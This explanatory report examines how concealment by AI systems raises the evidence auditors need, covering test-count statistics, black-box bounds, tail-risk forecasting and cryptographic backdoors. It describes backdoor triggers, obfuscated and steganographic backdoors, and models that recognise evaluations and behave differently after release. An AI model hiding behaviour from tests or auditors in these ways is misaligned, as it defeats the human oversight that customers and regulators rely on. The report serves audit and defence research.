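# How concealment by an AI system raises the information auditors need

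## What an auditor can see, and what it means for a system to hide something

An auditor of an artificial intelligence (AI) system examines it to reach a defensible conclusion about its safety. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and that companies sell as chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. The developer, the company that trains the model, usually keeps the details of its work private, so customers, insurers and governments must either take its word or rely on an outsider who has examined the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the outsider's job into verifying the developer's safety and security claims and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards.

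Some faults are in the open, and an auditor who looks long enough will find them. Others are concealed, meaning that some behaviour or design makes evidence of them harder for the auditor to find. The concealment may come from the developer or from the model. A model conceals a fault when something in its construction or training keeps the auditor from seeing it, whether or not the model has malice or an inner life. Researchers disagree about how much more an auditor has to see and test when a fault is concealed.

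### Grades of access

The access a developer grants limits what an auditor can find. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several grades of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. That is enough for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. For example, an auditor can send 500 requests for dangerous instructions and count how many the model fulfils. But the auditor can't tell from that count why the model refused the other requests, or how it would respond to requests nobody thought to send.

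White-box access adds the model's weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour), its activations (the intermediate values it computes between input and output) and the ability to train it further. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. A black-box auditor can pose as a conservative in one conversation and a liberal in the next, then compare the answers. A white-box auditor can build a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations, and test whether it can tell the two kinds of user apart. If no probe can, the model probably has no internal difference on which to base different treatment, though the probes may just be too weak. This result is also evidence about conversations the auditor never ran. Grey-box access, which gives a partial view of the internals, lies between the two.

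Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, logs, documents and staff. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets that found previously unnoticed hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related material. Questioning a finished model would probably not have traced a problem to that source. Real assessments combine different levels of access. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, draws on information from companies about how they use AI agents internally, on six benchmarks, and on eight open-ended challenge tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

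*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a respectable case for black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have, partly because black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". This is close to true for a system that hides nothing, since the same program answers the auditor and the customer, but the guarantee fails when a system conceals its behavior.

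### What a clean set of tests is worth

An average-case audit estimates how often a system fails on inputs drawn from a typical distribution, such as the requests customers sent last month. A worst-case audit has to hold even if someone built the system to defeat it or the system itself acts to defeat it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) criticises mainstream evaluation for reporting the average when safety depends on the worst case, because a system can score very well on average and still, on rare occasions, fail severely.

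The average case has simple arithmetic. Take a fault that strikes one input in 1,000, at random. A single test misses it with probability 0.999, and m independent tests all miss it with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself m times. An auditor who wants that probability to be 5% or less needs

(1 − p)^m ≤ 0.05, which gives m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

where p is the fault rate. For p = 0.001 the answer is 2,995 tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reports the same figure, along with 299 tests for a fault that strikes one input in 100 and 29,956 for one in 10,000. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so a rule of thumb follows: divide three by the fault rate. Many public test sets fall short of this. AdvBench, a widely cited collection of 520 harmful requests, would come back clean 59% of the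 time from a model with the one-in-1,000 fault.

If the fault is present, 2,995 tests have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. The chance that a system with a clean record is sound also depends on how likely the fault was before testing, so it need not be 95%. Suppose the system has either this fault or none. After 2,995 clean tests, the chance that the fault is present is just under 5% for an auditor who began at even odds, but 31% for one who began 90% sure of it.

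Even when a system conceals nothing, two problems raise the number of tests an auditor needs. The first is that tests may not be independent, since ten rewordings of one request do not amount to ten tests. Kaur gives the standard correction: if prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each family, the auditor needs roughly 1.9 times as many prompts, or about 5,700 instead of 2,995. The second is that a system may have faults nobody has thought of. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt an old statistical problem, estimating how likely the next animal a naturalist meets is to belong to an unlisted species, by replacing species with kinds of failure. Their procedure lets a developer check the result after every test and stop once the chance that the next session brings a new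 kind of failure falls below a chosen limit. On recorded sessions of coding agents, it needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify a limit of 10%. That is about as much testing as the single one-in-1,000 fault requires, for a much weaker guarantee. Li and colleagues also concede that no sampling method can bound the expected harm from events too rare to sample if the harm itself has no upper limit.

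This argument assumes that the fault does not depend on whether the system is being tested. The p in the formula is the rate at which the fault occurs during the test, but the auditor cares about the rate in use. The two rates agree for an open system when the test inputs resemble real ones. Kaur shows that the argument fails without that link. If all the harm comes from inputs that tests almost never include and users almost always supply, a clean test record places no limit on the harm in use.

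### Who hides what from whom

The two rates can differ even when nobody is hiding anything. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, describes a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. Neither the developer nor the auditor knows that the car handles snow badly, and the car cannot distinguish a test drive from a commute. Every source of evidence is still trustworthy, though each may be incomplete. The records will show how little snow the test data held, the engineers will admit it if the auditor asks, and a week of winter driving will reveal the fault at its true rate. The auditor needs more of these ordinary kinds of evidence, better targeted at the conditions in which the car is used.

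When a developer hides a behaviour in a model, the developer, or perhaps a single employee, knows what the behaviour is and what triggers it, but the auditor knows neither. The trigger is some feature of the input, such as a particular phrase. Engineers call a behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present a backdoor. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the auditor's tests can also use a cruder method, adjusting the model's output on just those tests and leaving the underlying flaw alone. Keeping the tests secret helps against that. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on a pilot by the auditing institute AVERI, about which Google DeepMind staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". But secrecy does not help against a trigger that the auditor would never think to type.

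Documents, logs and interviews are much less reliable when a developer is dishonest, because the developer writes the documents, keeps the logs and briefs the staff. Test results may hold only for the inputs tested. The weights are harder to falsify, provided that the auditor examines the same weights that customers use, and Brundage and colleagues list a statistical check for confirming this. Evidence the developer doesn't control, such as an inspection of the computing hardware or a whistleblower's account, becomes more useful. Brundage and colleagues account for dishonesty in their scale of assurance levels, on which the less demanding audits can catch a company's mistakes but are less likely to catch its deceptions.

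A model may also hide something from both its developer and its auditor. In this case, training produced the behaviour without anyone planting it, and nobody knows the trigger. Whatever separates the safe occasions from the unsafe ones is in the model's weights. The Decoder covered a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The study examined scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. It found signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which casts some doubt on the study's own results. Apollo Research (2026) has since warned that a system that is capable of deception and recognises an evaluation could look harmless during it and behave differently after release.

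When the developer is honest but the model is hiding a fault, an auditor can trust that the staff are honest and that their records were written in good faith, at least where the model did not help write them. But the staff do not know about the fault, so they cannot report or record it. The auditor has reason to doubt whatever the model outputs, including its test scores, its answers to questions about itself, and the reasoning it writes before it acts. The weights and activations remain as evidence, but how well anyone can read them is disputed.

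*Epistemic Norms* suggests that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. This is right in a limited sense. Suppose an auditor starts out 60% confident that a model is sound, and gives a 30% chance to an open fault that affects one input in 1,000 and a 10% chance to a hidden fault that never shows in tests. After 2,995 clean tests, the probability of the open fault falls to 2%, while the probability of a sound model rises to 84% and that of a hidden fault rises from 10% to 14%. But the odds of a sound model against a hidden fault are still six to one, and more tests of the same kind won't change them.

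Financial auditors have worked with a similar distinction for much longer. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, states that the risk of missing a material misstatement is higher for fraud than for error, and that procedures that detect errors may not detect fraud. This is because fraud may involve schemes to conceal it, such as forgery or false statements to the auditor, and collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. The risk is greater still when management commits the fraud, since management can often manipulate the records. The standard does not quantify these differences in risk.

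### The size of the gap

People have tried to estimate how much more evidence auditors need when an AI system conceals a fault. If the fault appears on one input in 1,000 in use but, because of concealment, on only one in 100,000 under test, the auditor needs about 300,000 clean tests instead of 3,000. A hundredfold increase is expensive but manageable with automated testing. If the trigger is a long random phrase that only its maker knows, no budget would cover the tests needed. Counting tests may also be the wrong approach altogether, because concealment may change the kind of evidence an auditor needs, from samples of behaviour to evidence about the model's insides or how it was made.

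There are four competing views of how much more information auditors need when a system may be hiding something. Theorists hold that the increase can be unmanageable. Srivastava argues that outside testing cannot settle the risk from a trigger that is rare in tests but common in use, and cryptographers have designed backdoors that go undetected even under full inspection. Advocates of deeper access, including Apollo Research, expect white-box and outside-the-box evidence to make the increase manageable. Others think present systems hide things too poorly for auditors to need worst-case audits yet. A fourth group would stop relying on detection for safety and rely instead on mathematical proof, repairs that remove a fault without first finding it, and trustworthy records of how a developer built and used a model.

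## Testing from outside: how many queries a hidden behaviour costs

An auditor needs about 3,000 tests to detect a fault that occurs at random on one input in 1,000. A fault that occurs only in response to a trigger can take far more tests to detect, because testers may almost never supply the trigger even if users supply it all the time. In a February 2026 preprint, Srivastava quantifies this problem for an auditor with black-box access.

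The auditor runs m tests to estimate the model's deployment risk, which is the average harm it does in use. The probability that a test input contains the trigger is ε, and the probability that an input in real use contains it is δ. L is the gap in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst outcome). If a model does no harm without its trigger, its deployment risk is δ times L.

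### Two models with the same test record

Suppose an auditor has one of two models and doesn't know which. One is safe. The other gives the same answers except on inputs that contain the trigger, where it does harm. The auditor draws m inputs at random from a test distribution. Each input lacks the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so all of them lack it with probability (1 − ε)^m. When that happens, both models give the same answers, so the auditor has to give the same risk estimate for both. Their true risks differ by δL, so no single estimate can be close to both.

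Srivastava turns this into a lower bound. Whatever method the auditor uses, for at least one of the two models

expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose a trigger appears in one test input in a million but in half of all inputs in use, and causes the worst possible harm, so that ε = 0.000001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. After 100,000 tests, (1 − ε)^m is still about 0.905 and the expected error is at least about 0.11, which is large given that the true risk is either 0 or 0.5. Going from 1,000 tests to 100,000 lowers the bound only from 0.125 to about 0.11. The bound also understates the error. If an auditor has seen no trigger, the safest estimate is 0.25, which is off by 0.25 whichever the true risk is. The bound is lower than this because the proof loses a factor of two when it converts the auditor's estimate into a yes-or-no verdict.

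The bound weakens once m approaches 1/ε, because the auditor then has a fair chance of meeting the trigger. To meet it at least once with probability 1 − η, the auditor needs about

m = ln(1/η)/ε

tests, where η is the chance of a miss that the auditor will tolerate. For the one-in-a-million trigger this comes to about 3 million tests for 95% and 4.6 million for 99%. A well-funded auditor with automated tools could run that many.

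Random testing can't realistically find a trigger that is a secret 128-bit string. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 such strings, so the same 95% chance of hitting the trigger takes about 10^39 tests, or about 3 × 10^22 years at a billion tests a second. The auditor doesn't know ε. Three million clean tests are good evidence against a trigger that appears in at least one in a million test inputs, but almost no evidence against a rarer one.

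*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends the limit to models that change after the audit. Two networks can have different weights and still give the same output on every possible input, so no number of queries can tell them apart. Yet one more round of routine training may leave one safe and make the other harmful. Because the update triggers the harmful behaviour, an auditor cannot elicit it by testing inputs alone.

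### When the auditor chooses the questions

Real auditors follow up odd answers and try variations on whatever worked before, rather than choosing their questions at random. Srivastava's second bound covers an auditor who chooses each question based on all the earlier answers.

The proof scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs. A hash function, which assigns each input a number that looks random, gives every input a value between 0 and 1, and the input is a trigger if its value falls below ε. Until the auditor hits a trigger, earlier answers give no hint about where the triggers lie, so every new question has the same chance ε of hitting one, however cleverly the auditor picks it. After m questions the chance of having hit any is at most mε. The resulting bound is

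expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers as before, this comes to about 0.0000002, roughly 500,000 times smaller than the bound for random testing, because it no longer depends on δ. Random scattering makes triggers as rare for users as for testers, so the hidden fault adds only εL to the risk in use, and an auditor who ignores it is off by only that much. Such a fault may still matter, since a service that handles a billion requests a day would set off a one-in-a-million fault about 1,000 times daily. But auditors worry most about faults that hardly ever show in tests and are common in use.

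Srivastava concedes that statistics alone cannot produce a trigger that is rare for every tester yet common in use, and calls such a trigger a "computational phenomenon". Srivastava then builds one from a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute forwards but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves when the function, applied to the second part, gives the first. Someone with the key can compute the matching second part for any request and attach it, which makes δ equal to 1. For a tester without the key, each random pair has a one in 2^n chance of triggering the misbehaviour, where n is the length of each part in bits. The result holds only if the tester cannot run the function forwards, since anyone who could would pick a second part and compute the first from it.

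The concession goes further than it needs to. Random scattering makes triggers as likely to appear in tests as in real use only because it ignores what users will type. Suppose a developer plants a single random 128-bit password as the trigger and ships software that adds it to every customer's request. The trigger is then present in all real use, but a tester without the password has almost no chance of guessing it, however much computing power they have. This difference comes from the developer's secret and requires no unproven cryptographic assumption. Cryptography starts to matter when the auditor can also read the model and might find a stored password there, and cryptographers have designed backdoors for that case too.

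A model that recognises tests might achieve the same separation without an accomplice. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that black-box tests of a possibly scheming model reassure only to the extent that the model cannot reliably distinguish them from deployment. If it can, the features that mark a request as genuine serve as the trigger, since they are common in deployment by definition but rare in tests because testers fail to reproduce them.

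These arguments describe the worst case for a black-box audit. Srivastava says that the bounds concern models built to be as hard as possible to audit and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The bounds also assume that the faulty model matches the safe one exactly on every input without the trigger, but a real concealed behaviour may affect ordinary answers too. If it produced a recognisable oddity in one ordinary answer in 1,000, about 3,000 tests would probably reveal it, provided the auditor knew that a clean model would not produce the same oddity.

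### What a probe adds

Srivastava also considers an auditor with white-box access and a probe for whether the trigger is active. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggered inputs it flags plus the share of ordinary inputs it correctly passes, minus one. A perfect probe has γ = 1, and a coin toss has γ = 0. To estimate the deployment risk to within ε_R, with at most a probability η of missing that target, the paper gives the following as enough samples:

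m ≥ (18/(γ²ε_R²)) ln(12/η).

The number of samples needed no longer depends on how rare the trigger is in tests, so it would be the same for the 128-bit string as for a common phrase. With ε_R and η both at 0.05, a probe that is right nine times in ten on both kinds of input (γ = 0.8) needs about 62,000 samples, and one that is right six times in ten (γ = 0.2) needs about 990,000. Both figures are far smaller than 10^39.

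Most of the reduction in queries comes from assuming that the auditor can sample inputs from real use as well as from tests. The auditor needs that many inputs from each, and with enough requests from real use the difficulty largely disappears. An auditor who could score the harm done in about 740 randomly chosen real requests could average the scores to estimate the true risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper also uses for its own count, and it requires no probe.

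The probe result also contains a mistake, because the paper's correction for the probe's errors doesn't remove the bias from its harm estimates. For example, a model that does full harm on the 10% of real inputs that contain its trigger, and none on the rest, has a true risk of 10%. With the probe that is right nine times in ten and unlimited samples from real use, the paper's estimate settles at about 1.2%, well outside the promised margin of 5 percentage points. Correcting the algebra cancels out the probe and leaves the plain average of the harm scores.

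A probe still helps an auditor who can obtain real requests but cannot score the harm, perhaps because the damage appears only months later. The auditor can use it to estimate how common the trigger is and then treat every triggered request as fully harmful, which gives an upper bound on the risk the trigger adds. By the same inequality, estimating the trigger's frequency to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 1,150 requests at γ = 0.8 and about 18,400 at γ = 0.2.

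Concealment threatens both things this method needs. The developer holds the requests from real use, and a dishonest developer can hand over only a selection. An auditor can build a substitute by guessing what users type, and Srivastava accounts for this by adding an error term that grows with the distance between the substitute and the real requests. If half of the real requests contain triggers and the substitute contains none, that term can be as large as 0.5, which was the whole range in dispute.

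The probe's quality is even harder to establish. Measuring it requires examples of inputs that contain the trigger, and the auditor wants a probe because such examples are missing. Suppose tests on artificial backdoors suggest that the probe is right nine times in ten, but it fires on the real trigger only one time in ten, the same rate as on ordinary inputs. It will then flag 10% of requests however common the trigger is. After subtracting that 10% as false alarms, the auditor will conclude that the trigger never occurs. Collecting more samples will narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

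### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Auditors can plausibly learn about rare failures from far fewer tests than these counts suggest, because a test can yield more than a pass or a fail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Most of the requests that the model had seemed to refuse safely therefore had a small chance of drawing a harmful answer, which one try was unlikely to show even though the model was concealing nothing.

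In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small chances to predict failures at a much larger scale. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. In any large set of queries, a few have much higher elicitation probabilities than the rest, and much of the risk comes from those few. Jones and colleagues measure how the highest probabilities rise as the set grows and extend the trend to larger, untested sets.

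As a simple example of the kind of trend they fit, suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in 10,000 tries (10^−4) and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000 (10^−3). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.25 for the worst of 10,000 and about 1.7 for the worst of 100,000. An auditor who has tested only 1,000 queries can then estimate that the worst of 100,000 would succeed about one time in 50.

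Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach them. They justify the line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, whatever distribution they came from. One of these, the Gumbel pattern, makes the line straight. They chose this pattern by analogy with how language models improve during training, so it is a reasonable guess that the experiments have to confirm.

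The forecasts were mostly accurate. The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. When forecasting the risk from the single worst query, the method underestimated it 34% of the time across all settings, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they can lead a developer to go ahead with an unsafe model. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a particular instruction for making chlorine gas, because sampling whole answers takes much more computation. A smaller experiment with sampled answers gave similar results.

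Later methods need fewer samples to measure small probabilities. Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight the results to correct for the change. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as one-thousandth of a harmful answer in the estimate. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the unaltered model directly, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities near one in 10,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model to make the rare event more common, and measure probabilities down to one in a billion. They used two small models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters, and in their main tests they estimated how often a chosen word or word fragment would appear. Both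 methods require white-box access.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare behaviour from outside the model, with as few as 200 queries. They score how severe each answer is, keep the fraction of prompts with the worst answers, search similar prompts for worse ones, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, five rounds reach behaviour that one prompt in 100,000 would produce. They looked for wastefully long or repetitive output and found it in every model they tried, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the probabilities refer to prompts assembled from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

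All of these methods rely on the likelihood of failure varying gradually between similar prompts. A model that has learned to refuse requests for poison recipes refuses some phrasings more firmly than others, and an auditor can use the weaker refusals to see where and how fast the model's resistance declines. Angell and colleagues found a question about spreading xenophobia that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, answered harmfully less than once in a million tries, while a paraphrase drew a harmful answer 19% of the time. That is a sharp change, but an auditor can still find it by trying paraphrases.

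A backdoored model may behave exactly like a clean one until the full password appears. On any test without the password, its ten highest scores are then the same as the clean model's, so the fitted line and the forecast are also the same. Srivastava's bound applies to the forecaster too, because it holds for anything an auditor can compute from the model's answers. Jones and colleagues avoid the bound by assuming that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which sets ε equal to δ and so rules out this kind of concealment.

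The newer methods have the same problem. The approach of Eshra and colleagues can't make progress when every prompt without the password is equally harmless, because no near miss ranks above any other. Yang and colleagues explain that a score can guide the search only if it is informative before the event occurs. Their method and that of Angell and colleagues also hold the input fixed, so they can correctly measure that a model is safe on a given prompt to one part in a billion without showing whether it is safe on the same prompt with a password attached.

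How much this matters depends on the kind of concealment. If a developer has planted a password, the change in behaviour can be completely abrupt. If a model behaves well because it recognises tests, the change may be more gradual. The model might occasionally misbehave in the most convincing tests. An auditor could then rank the tests by realism and see whether misbehaviour increases with it. A forecast based on that trend would still have to extend beyond the most realistic test to real use, where the assumption of a common distribution fails.

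Jones and colleagues suggest also running their forecast during deployment, on the queries users send. That would remove the mismatch between tests and use, and it could give early warning of a failure that grows gradually. But if a trigger caused the failure abruptly, the data would show no sign of it before the first harmful answer to a user.

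## Undetectable backdoors: when full inspection is not enough

An auditor who reads a model's weights may find a password stored there. But cryptographers have shown that a developer can hide a backdoor in some kinds of model even from an auditor who reads everything, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as most experts believe.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants.

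They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the altered model from one that honest training would have produced. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. Its success is measured by its advantage:

advantage = |P(it flags a backdoored model) − P(it flags a clean model)|.

For an undetectable backdoor, the advantage of any efficient procedure in telling backdoored models from clean ones shrinks towards zero faster than one over any power of the key's length. An efficient audit that wrongly flags 5% of clean models will therefore flag only about 5% of backdoored ones.

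### A trigger that nobody can forge

The first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues concerns an auditor with black-box access. It relies on digital signatures, which let a phone check that a software update comes from its maker. The maker keeps secret the key needed to produce signatures and publishes another key that anyone can use to check them. The altered model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature on the rest. If so, it gives whatever answer the holder of the signing key wants. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer.

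Suppose an auditor can query both the clean model and the altered one, and has an efficient method for finding an input on which they differ. The models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so the method must produce a valid signature without the signing key. Anyone could then forge signatures by building a public verification key into a model and running the method on it. If the signature scheme is secure, no such method exists. The theorem covers every training procedure and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

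A random password would defeat a black-box auditor just as well, but a signature also prevents auditors who have the weights or records of past use from triggering the backdoor. The weights contain only the verification key, so even an auditor who reads all of them can't construct an input that sets it off. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs, even for applications the observer chose, gives the observer no noticeable help in making new ones. If the bank's logs contained 1,000 doctored applications, an auditor could confirm that each carried a valid signature but could not make another.

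Reading the network can still expose this backdoor. The part that checks signatures runs alongside the original model and overrides its answer, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to disguise it. An auditor who recognises it knows the model has a backdoor, which is enough to fail the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch versions that look more like an ordinary trained network, but they don't prove that these are undetectable. The theorem doesn't address how hard it would be to pick out a signature check among billions of weights.

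### Honest training with tampered random numbers

The second theorem allows the auditor to see the architecture, all the weights and the training data. It applies to a much narrower kind of model, which uses a 2007 technique called random Fourier features. The model turns each input into many cosine waves with random settings, and training decides only how much each wave counts in a vote:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

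where x is the input, the gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and the wᵢ are learned. An honest company draws the gᵢ from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks normal but in which the numbers bunch together at regular intervals along one secret direction. Someone who knows the direction can shift an input slightly along it to reverse every wave, and with them the result of the vote.

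Detecting this bunching without knowing the direction is a version of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. Earlier work showed that an efficient solution to that problem would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers rely on those lattice problems being hard.

The theorem follows because the backdoor changes only how the random numbers are chosen, and the training that follows is unaltered and efficient. If an auditor could tell backdoored models from clean ones, anyone could test a set of numbers for tampering by training a model with them and asking the auditor which kind it was, which would also solve the lattice problems.

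The result holds even if the company hands over the random numbers, so the auditor needs evidence of where they came from, not only a log of them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the numbers, that the company could prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. Combined with proof that the company ran the prescribed training on those numbers, any of these would rule out the backdoor without the auditor having to search for it. The proof of training takes considerably more computation than the training alone. It also works only when the client prescribes the training method, whereas developers of large language models design their own.

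This backdoor is weaker than the signature in other respects. The key is the difference between a doctored input and the original, so a single pair of them in a log would reveal the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives the company little power that an ordinary attacker lacks.

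### Missing data and missing computing power

A black-box auditor looking for a 128-bit password lacks data, because the answers collected so far fit both a clean model and a faulty one.

If the random Fourier features model has enough waves, an auditor with its weights already has enough information to detect the bunching in them. Finding it would take a search through all the possible directions, and the auditor lacks the computing power for that because the search time grows faster than any fixed power of the number of input dimensions. More queries or activation records wouldn't help, since anyone with the weights can already compute the model's answer to any input and every activation along the way.

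An auditor with white-box access to these models can read every weight and still detect a backdoor no better than by guessing. But evidence from outside the model, such as a doctored input from a log, a leaked key, or a trustworthy record of how the company drew its random numbers, would remove the need for the search.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a case in which even unlimited computing power would not be enough to detect a backdoor. They study deep networks whose first layer is a fixed set of random numbers that compresses the input, and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Their backdoor lets the trainer change any input substantially while barely changing the output. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, a network's internal summary of an ankle boot was much closer to its summary of an altered version of that picture than to its summary of another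 boot. A trainer could use such a backdoor to make a security system miss something it should notice.

The tampered and honest versions of these networks are so similar statistically that no auditor can tell them apart with an advantage much above √(m/n), where the first layer compresses n numbers into m. If it compresses a million numbers into 100, this limit is 0.01, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. An auditor with that advantage who starts at even odds would be right about 50.5% of the time.

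Honest networks of this kind also contain possible keys. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find all of them, but would find about as many in an honest network as in a tampered one. The dishonest trainer has an advantage only because it chose a key first and then drew the first layer's random numbers to fit it. The weights therefore contain almost no evidence of tampering. The auditor is again missing data, because inspecting the model more thoroughly can't show how the trainer drew those numbers.

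### Hiding a backdoor by scrambling the network

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a developer could hide a backdoor from a white-box auditor in neural networks generally. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) showed that a developer can if they obfuscate the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code is very hard to understand. An honest developer might do this to protect trade secrets, or to stop others from extracting private training data from the weights.

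An honest developer converts the trained network into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. A dishonest developer does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no efficient auditor can tell the two resulting networks apart, even with all the weights, and that the backdoor is non-replicable.

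The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that the developer has an efficient method of indistinguishability obfuscation. Such a method obfuscates programs so that any two of the same size and behaviour become indistinguishable. In 2021 cryptographers showed how to build one from well-studied assumptions.

The original attack hides its signal in tiny changes to numerical inputs, such as the last digit of a salary. Text has no equivalent, so to extend the attack to language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in innocent-looking text. The trigger could then be an ordinary-looking prompt.

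Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as inefficient and far from practical, and note that the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits too. An auditor could refuse to approve an obfuscated model and ask for the original network, but would then also need evidence that the released model came from it.

### Catching a trigger when it arrives

Declaring a model free of backdoors is harder than recognising a trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the easier task. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender, in which the defender can read the model completely:

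1. The attacker chooses a clean function, which answers 0 or 1 to every input, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the clean function on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger. The defender must say which.

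The trigger is random because the defender could not win otherwise. If the attacker knew the trigger in advance, they could start with a clean function that had an exception at that input and create the altered function by removing the exception, so the two cases could look the same.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on ε and on the flexibility of the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues measure flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The defender's best chance of winning is

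1 − (a constant) × (VC dimension) × ε,

or one half if that is larger. Even for an enormously flexible class, with a VC dimension of 10^18, a trigger that is one string among all 128-bit strings makes the product of VC dimension and ε only about 3 × 10^−21, so the defender would almost never lose.

The defender wins by labeling random inputs with the suspect function, training new functions on small samples of them, and taking a vote of the new functions' outputs on the input in question. The samples almost certainly leave out the trigger, so the new functions predict the clean function's output. If the suspect function's output differs from the vote, the defender flags the input.

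The method in this proof takes exponential time. If a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples, the defender can use it to defend the class efficiently. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include most practical computations.

In the proof, the attacker obfuscates a clean function that uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers. The altered function contains an incomplete key that doesn't determine the answer on the trigger, and the attacker writes in the wrong answer there. The proof also uses an intermediate function, which has the same incomplete key but the right answer written in. This function behaves exactly like the clean one, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The defender can't distinguish it from the altered function either,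 because telling the right answer from the wrong one requires the complete key. The defender therefore can't distinguish the clean function from the altered one.

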